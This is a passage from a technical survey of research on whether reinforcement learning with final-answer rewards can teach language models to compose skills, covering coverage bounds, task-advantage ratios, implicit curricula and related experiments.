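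The argument for the reverse transfer is much simpler. If a mistake in the first operation always ruins the sequence, a model that gets 90% of sequences right must get at least 90% of first operations right. The bound has no factor of T because every sequence has a first operation, whatever its length. The guarantee covers only the kinds of operation that sequences start with, and it weakens if the model can notice and repair a mistake.

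### Choosing between branches

When operations form a single chain, exactly one of them is ready at each step. Mixed chains can still produce inputs that are rare in single-operation data, such as a deletion from a tree right after several insertions. More varied single-operation prompts could cover those cases.

With branches, several operations can be ready at once. After splitting the list 4, −1, the model can summarize either number next, so the decision context contains two items. A prompt for a single operation always has one. So a(c) is zero for every context with two or more different items, no matter how many single-operation prompts the training data contain. The bound no longer applies in those contexts, and even perfect accuracy on single operations doesn't constrain what the model will do there.

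The merge is different because a prompt could give the model two summaries to combine. Training may still cover the merge poorly if the examples rarely contain the kinds of summary that long branches produce.

The missing choice can be easy. In the example, either number is a valid next step, but the model can still lose track of the unfinished branch or merge too early. Only contexts that contain the choice can directly train the model to avoid those mistakes, although it may have learned to avoid them before reinforcement learning began.

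### Support of the training data and support of the base model

In the data-structure study, a context c is outside the training distribution when a(c) = 0, which is a property of the training prompts. Whether the context is outside the base model's support depends on q(v | prefix), the base model's next-token probabilities. The coverage conditions for policy gradient divide by the base model's probability of a response, whereas C_T divides by a context's share of the training data.

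Neither kind of support implies the other, so four cases are possible:

| | Right step already likely under the base model | Right step very unlikely under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| **Context appears in training** | Training can make the step more reliable | Rewards may be too rare to learn from |
| **Context missing from training** | The model may succeed without practice | Success depends on transfer from other contexts |

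Choosing between two unfinished branches could easily belong in the lower left cell. Pretraining data contain a lot of code that processes trees branch by branch, and an instruction-tuned model has probably learned something from it. Performance collapsed on branching tasks, so training on single operations wasn't enough, but this doesn't establish that the right next tokens had a low probability.

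In reinforcement learning, the two kinds of support also interact, because the model generates its own prefixes. A prompt that asks for ten operations makes the later states reachable, but if the model always makes a mistake at the third operation, it is never trained on the fourth from a correct state. The contexts that training covers therefore depend on the model's probabilities as well as on the prompts.

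The study's models improved within 30 updates, which suggests that they could already solve some of the training sequences fairly often. If correct responses had a total probability of 10⁻⁵, the 19,200 responses in a run would contain only about 0.2 correct ones on average. The models' chance of solving sequences of 30 operations may have been below a practical threshold before training, but the final accuracy can't establish that. The experiment is mainly evidence about which training data generalize, and it leaves open whether reinforcement learning can reach solutions that the base model almost never samples.

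### Extracting reusable parts from complete solutions

If a model learns single operations from whole sequences, training must somehow separate a solution into parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (ICML 2026) offers a theory of how this could work. It treats a written solution as the result of two kinds of hidden choices. *Skills* are operations, such as reversing a string. *Routing mechanisms* determine each operation's input, such as the previous result alone or the two previous results joined together.

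The first theorem gives conditions under which the full distribution of solutions determines the hidden choices, up to their names. Three of the assumptions carry most of the weight:

- Each hidden choice leaves at least one visible sign that depends on no other hidden choice.
- Different options for a choice have different visible consequences.
- No two hidden choices are connected to exactly the same things.

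If "reverse" always came directly before "double each letter", for example, nobody could tell from the solutions whether these were two operations or one. A reader could tell they were separate if "reverse" also came before other operations.

Because the theorem assumes exact knowledge of the distribution, it shows only that the solutions contain the information about the parts, not that GRPO or any other training method extracts it from a finite sample.

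For the parts to fit together in a new problem, a second theorem requires that every local combination the problem needs, meaning a choice together with the lower-level choices it coordinates, has occurred in a valid solution to some training problem. The whole solution can be new. With 24 functions there are 13,824 possible chains of three but only 576 ordered pairs of neighbours. If the pairs were the only combinations that mattered, 288 well-chosen chains could cover them all. Like the coverage factor, this condition concerns the training problems and doesn't involve how likely the base model is to write any of the solutions.

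The base model's probabilities enter through a third result, on how rewards favour useful combinations. Let p be the current model's chance of using a certain combination on a problem, and Δ the difference in success rate between responses that use it and responses that don't. Among correct responses, the share that use the combination exceeds p by

p(1 − p)Δ / P(correct)

Suppose a model uses a combination in 10% of its responses, and succeeds 50% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it. The combination then appears in 36% of correct responses, so training on those responses favours it. The theorem requires only that p lie strictly between 0 and 1. This condition concerns exact support, so it doesn't limit how many samples training would need.

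The formula applies equally to rejection fine-tuning, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning did so much better in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

### How the supervised data affect what reinforcement learning adds

In the string experiments that accompany the theory, both training stages used chains of three functions, and the tests used new combinations of two to eight functions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average over supervised training alone. The gain was much smaller on combinations the model had already seen. This fits the idea that the model had learned reusable parts, though the large gain on single functions could also have come from learning to stop after one step, since the model had only seen chains of three.

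Another experiment removed one routing mechanism from the reinforcement learning data, and accuracy fell on new chains that needed it. Restoring it in shorter chains recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than restoring it in longer ones. Short chains may make it easier to learn what the mechanism does.

Leaving functions out of supervised training lowered final accuracy, even though reinforcement learning later included them. In one comparison, supervised training covered either all the functions or all but four, while reinforcement learning always used the full set. After both stages, accuracy on new pairs was 67% with full supervised coverage and 52% without it. On new triples, it was 55% with full coverage and 36% without it.

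Performance on new chains improved most when supervised training and reinforcement learning had no chains in common, and least when supervised training had already covered every chain used in reinforcement learning. In the theory, this comes from exploration beyond the supervised examples. A simpler contributing factor may be that models already solve most of the chains they have seen, leaving fewer mistakes to learn from.

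Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reach a less favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and Llama-3.1-8B to write programs from a fixed set of small functions. A handful of supervised examples taught the models to compose functions if no shortcut could replace the full chain. Ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability to compose functions but did not extend it to deeper programs.

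Both groups find that the supervised examples largely determine what reinforcement learning can build on. Their results on depth differ. Practice on chains of three string functions improved performance on longer chains, but practice on programs produced no similar improvement. This may be because a string problem names every function and gives their order, so the model only has to carry out the plan, whereas a model writing a program must also work out which functions it needs.

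## Theorems on when final-answer rewards can teach composition

The experiments on composition differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why reinforcement learning succeeds in some and fails in others. Two theoretical papers from February 2026 simplify the problem by assuming that the model can already perform every step and only has to learn to combine them. Both prove that a reward for the final answer can be enough. They also identify two ways training can fail. It can settle on a wrong chain of steps that sometimes earns the reward, or it can stall because the long problems are too far beyond the short ones.

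### The task-advantage ratio

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) treat a response as a sequence of S choices. At each step the model picks one of a fixed set of *tasks*, such as copying the last symbol, and the task determines the next token. One sequence of tasks passes the checker on every prompt, and others may pass sometimes. Training adjusts a separate score for each task at each step but never changes what the tasks do.

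For each prompt in a batch, the model samples responses until one passes, and the update then makes the choices in that response more likely. Wrong responses play no part, and there is no KL penalty. Whether a task gains or loses depends on its *task-advantage ratio* at that step:

ρ = P(correct | the model picks this task) / P(correct | the model picks another task)

The expected change in the task's score is proportional to

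P(task | correct) − P(task) = P(task | correct) × (1 − P(task)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

Training therefore favors a task if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1, the same rule as for useful combinations in the previous section.

The main theorem assumes that the right task at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some α above zero, and that every other task has a ratio below 1. This must hold at the start and for every later model in which no right task has become less likely. If p is the lowest starting probability of any right task, the success rate reaches 1 − ε after a number of updates proportional to

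(1 + 1/α) × S² / min(ε, p)²

up to logarithmic factors. The batch size in the proof also grows with S², so the total number of correct responses grows with S⁴, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

However, the theorem counts updates and correct responses, not attempts. The table compares three checkers for a 20-step chain in which the model picks between two tasks at each step and is right half the time.

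| What the checker accepts | Success rate before training | Ratio for the right task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fully correct chain | about 1 in a million | infinite |
| Any chain, but each wrong step halves the chance | 0.3% | 2 |
| The right answer to a parity problem | 50% | 1.000002 |

In the first row the ratio is as favorable as possible, because one wrong step rules out success. The theorem guarantees fast learning, but each correct response takes about a million attempts, and that number doubles with every extra step. Sampling "until one passes" therefore runs into the same exponential barrier for outcome rewards.

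The parity problem has the opposite difficulty. The model reads a string of +1s and −1s, decides for each symbol whether to include it in a running product, and earns the reward if the final product is right. Any wrong selection of symbols still gives the right product half the time, so rewards are common. But a correct choice at one step helps only if all 19 others are correct too, so it raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.0001%, and α is 1/2¹⁹. A large correct mass helps little here because the reward hardly depends on the steps.

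Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems resemble the second row, since a model can often recover from a mistake but does better without it. The ratio then stays the same however long the chain is. That seems plausible for many problems, but they don't measure the ratio in a real language model.

### When the starting probability decides the outcome

The ratio also depends on the base model, as the paper's smallest example shows. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two tokens, each 1 or 2. Before training, each token is 1 with probability p₀, regardless of the prompt or any earlier token. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, but accepts 2, 2 only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 therefore earns the reward every time, and always writing 2 earns it half the time.

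Suppose the model writes 1 at one position. The response passes if the other token is also 1, which has probability p₀. If the model writes 2 instead, the response passes only if the other token is 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p₀)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore

ρ = 2p₀ / (1 − p₀)

It exceeds 1 only when p₀ is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, training ends at a 100% success rate if p₀ starts above 1/3 and at 50% if it starts below.

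| p₀ | Success rate before training | Ratio for writing 1 | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 34.4% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 33.5% | 0.86 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 34.0% | 1.33 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 2.00 | 100% |

The success rate before training doesn't predict the result. The model with p₀ = 0.25 starts with a slightly higher success rate than the one with p₀ = 0.40 but ends with a much lower one. The initial success rate is p₀² + (1 − p₀)²/2, which is lowest at p₀ = 1/3, so training to increase it lowers p if p₀ is below 1/3 and raises p if p₀ is above 1/3.

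With p₀ = 0.30, the base model writes the fully correct chain in 9% of responses and gives each correct token a probability of 30%, so the chain is inside the threshold support at every level and at any reasonable threshold. Training still drives its probability towards zero. On prompt 2, where no other response passes, the base model would almost certainly succeed within 128 attempts, but after enough training the model would fail in practically all of them. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to find the right chain even when the chain is in the base model's support, sampling takes little compute, and the reward is never wrong.

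The example also gives an exact mechanism for the lost questions in the pass@k studies. Because the model makes the same choices on both prompts, the change that improves its results on one worsens them on the other.

### How short problems bring long ones within reach

In Barzilai and colleagues' model, every step has its own scores, so training on a short chain can't help with a later step of a longer one. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that applies what it learns at one step to all the others.

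The prompt lists L operations, and the model has to apply them to a starting state in order. For example, the state could be the order of some cards, and each operation a way to rearrange them. One part of the transformer already turns a state and an operation into the next state almost perfectly, and it stays fixed. The other part, an *attention layer*, sets how much each operation contributes at the current step. It starts by weighting all operations equally and has to learn to pick out the next one to apply.

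If the attention layer gives the right operation weight a, the right next state is about d^(Ca) times as likely as an unrelated one, where d is the number of possible states and C is a constant of the fixed part. There are about d unrelated states, so the right one is more likely than all of them combined only if Ca is above about 1. With equal weights in a problem of L steps, a is 1/L, so L must be less than about C.

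Huang and colleagues prove that final-answer rewards can teach a model to solve problems of up to C steps. When training uses only problems longer than 2C steps, the model starts at the success rate of a random guess, 1/d, and the training signal is exponentially small in the problem length L. Supervised training doesn't have this problem, because it corrects every step.

For example, take a 45-step problem with 100 states, C = 5 and equal weights. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives the right next state a probability of about 1.3% at each step, although it would be almost certain of that state if the prompt listed only that operation. Its probability of getting all 45 steps right is about 10⁻⁸⁵. But it gets the final state right about 1% of the time by luck, so pass@k would suggest that the base model can solve the problem.

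Adding short problems changes this. Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated one. The chance of solving a problem with L steps is then about Δ^L, apart from lucky guesses, and the training signal from such problems is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The signal is negligible while the model is bad at each step and fades again once the model is nearly perfect. Short problems produce a useful signal first. Because problems of every length train the same attention scores, training on short problems also raises Δ on longer ones, which eventually produce a useful signal of their own. Huang and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum* because the order from easy to hard emerges without anyone scheduling it.

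The handover works well only if the next problems aren't too much longer. A longer prompt spreads attention over more operations, so it needs sharper scores, and by the time the scores are sharp enough, the model may have almost nothing left to learn from the short problems. The table continues the example with 100 states and C = 5, and shows the point at which the model first gets every step right in 1% of its attempts at the longer problems.

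| Length of the longer problems | Weight on the right operation there | Weight in five-step problems | Mistakes per step in five-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 26% | 55% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 35 steps | 29% | 78% | about 1 in 570,000 |

Training has to reach this point mostly on the signal from the five-step problems. With a jump to 35 steps, that signal is nearly 300 times weaker at the end than with a jump to 15, so training goes through a long plateau with no visible improvement.

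The theorems cover a mix in which each problem length is R times the one before. If R is large and grows with d, training plateaus for a long time before the model learns each new length, and then accuracy rises suddenly to near-perfect. If R is a moderate constant of at least 2, the plateaus are shorter by a factor of at least d^(C²/(C + R)), ignoring logarithms. In both cases, the model masters the longest problems after a number of updates polynomial in d.

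This result goes further than the earlier toy example with one shared parameter. It shows that rewarding only final answers can make correct chains nearly certain even when they start far outside the base model's whole-response threshold support. This doesn't contradict the exponential barrier, because the barrier's worst cases share almost nothing between prompts. In the 45-step example, training would also raise the probability of each correct token from 1.3% to nearly 100%, so the token-level claim also fails at a threshold such as 5%.

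*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different task, in which a one-layer transformer has to follow a chain of n links to its end. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few links of the end, the model learns to follow chains of any length in a time that grows with n². The proof also excludes problems of intermediate difficulty, but experiments suggest this exclusion isn't necessary. If every problem starts at a distance from the end proportional to n, the model's responses hardly change for a time exponential in n.

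### Mixing easy and hard problems in practice

In Huang and colleagues' small-scale experiment, with 96 states, a mix of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems produced steady progress from one length to the next. With only 5- and 35-step problems, the success rate on the longer ones stayed near zero throughout the run.

They also trained two Qwen models to multiply numbers of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit problems. When trained only on five-digit problems, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. Training on mixes with small gaps between lengths produced stepwise progress, while mixes with large gaps left accuracy on the longest problems at zero. The comparison is harder to interpret for the larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, because the longest problems had 10 digits in one mix and 18 in the other.

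Ran-Milo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations at difficulty 15. Training only at that difficulty gave an accuracy of 52.9%, while training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mix of difficulties 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although the model never practiced the difficulty it was tested on. Training only on hard problems did much worse but avoided the complete failure that the theorem describes, presumably because a pretrained model sometimes solves them.

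Results on ordinary mathematics are less encouraging. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it almost never solved, either alone or together with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the number of hard problems solved then levelled off lower than with the hard problems alone. Adding problems that the model solved 60% of the time was worse still. In a test with one hard problem, adding a closely related easy problem did less damage than adding an unrelated one but still slowed learning.

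These results may partly reflect a gap in difficulty, since few problems had success rates between almost zero and 30%. But a gap explains only why easy problems didn't help with hard ones, not why they would interfere. Easy problems can interfere with hard ones in a real model, but not in Huang and colleagues' transformer, where every problem pushes the attention scores in the same direction. An easy mathematics problem may also contain none of the steps that a hard one needs.

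If suitable intermediate problems don't exist, researchers can make them. Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem, and what it learned from these easier versions carried over to the original problems. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that cutting long problems into short blocks can keep the work required from growing exponentially. The base model then needs a reasonable chance of solving a short block rather than the whole problem. However, their algorithm needs more than a final-answer reward because it has to check the state at the end of a block.

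Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a simple model without language in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*. They find that useful curricula both make rewards less rare and steer training away from inferior solutions.

### What 0/1 rewards need to discover new strategies

In a 2025 blog post, Setlur and Kumar accept that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model under common conditions: responses limited to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, narrow sets of training problems, and rewards of 0 or 1 for the final answer. The easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat what already succeeded, so likely solutions become more likely and responses get shorter.

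They argue that the same simple reward can lead to new strategies if chaining skills within a response increases the model's reward. This mainly requires an *asymmetry* between skills, and their main example is a model that checks answers better than it produces them. Such a model can propose an answer, check it, and try again if it is wrong. Responses with more rounds are right more often, so training reinforces them, and responses grow longer. The token limit must also be large enough for several attempts.

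*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this in a formula. If each attempt fails with probability p, the attempts are independent and the model checks them perfectly, then all k attempts fail with probability p^k. With p = 0.9, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of 22 attempts succeeds about 90% of the time. If the model can't check its work at all, extra attempts don't help, because it can't tell which answer to give. Imperfect checking falls in between. A model that recognizes every right answer but also accepts one wrong answer in ten gives the right answer at most about 53% of the time, however many attempts it makes.

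In Barzilai and colleagues' terms, checking has a ratio above 1 only if the model is good at it. The experiments fit this. Llama3.2-3B could check its equations in Countdown, and after training it kept improving when given 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. On multiplication, where it rarely checked its work, 16 times as many tokens added at most 2% to its accuracy. After Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned the model on multiplication examples that included checks, reinforcement learning produced longer responses, and accuracy on multiplication also rose with more tokens.

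The experiments support the claim that checking makes longer reasoning worthwhile, but they are weaker evidence that the result is outside the base model's support. Setlur and Kumar note that the base model is unlikely to write the long chains that training produces, but that is true of nearly any long response. A higher probability of correct responses on problems that the base model can't solve by repeated sampling would be stronger evidence. The final *e3* model beat its starting model at pass@32 on two competition benchmarks, but 32 attempts are too few to detect rare successes.

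### What the assumptions leave out

Both theorems assume the model can already perform the individual steps, so they don't apply when it lacks an operation. They also cover little of the problem of choosing operations. Barzilai and colleagues use the same sequence of tasks for every prompt, and Huang and colleagues list the operations in the prompt, so the model only has to match each one to its position.

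The two papers study opposite extremes of sharing between steps. In one, each step has separate scores, so nothing learned at one step transfers to another, while in Huang and colleagues' transformer, improving one step improves them all. Yuan and colleagues' string experiment suggests that real models are somewhere in between, since practice on pairs helped with longer chains, but less than full transfer would predict.

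The failure below p₀ = 1/3 depends on a similar restriction, which is that the model can't base its second token on its first. If it could, training would teach it to follow a 1 with another 1. Starting with 1 would then succeed nearly every time and starting with 2 at most half the time, so the ratio for the first token would rise above 1 and training would recover. Transformers take earlier tokens into account, so they can avoid this failure more easily. A model can still fail this way if the better first token becomes too rare to sample before the model has learned what should follow it.

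Neither proof fully accounts for sampling. Barzilai and colleagues leave failed attempts out of their count, and Huang and colleagues assume that training follows the exact average gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses. On a long plateau, the noise in that estimate could easily exceed the useful signal, so training might never leave a plateau that it would eventually leave under the theorem's assumptions.

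Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their problems differ only in length, whereas hard problems in practice may also require rarer skills or appear in unfamiliar settings. They also assume that applying the operations in the wrong order almost never gives the right final state, so that, apart from luck, a reward indicates correct reasoning. This assumption matters because, in the p₀ example, a wrong chain displaced the right one even though it earned the reward only half the time.
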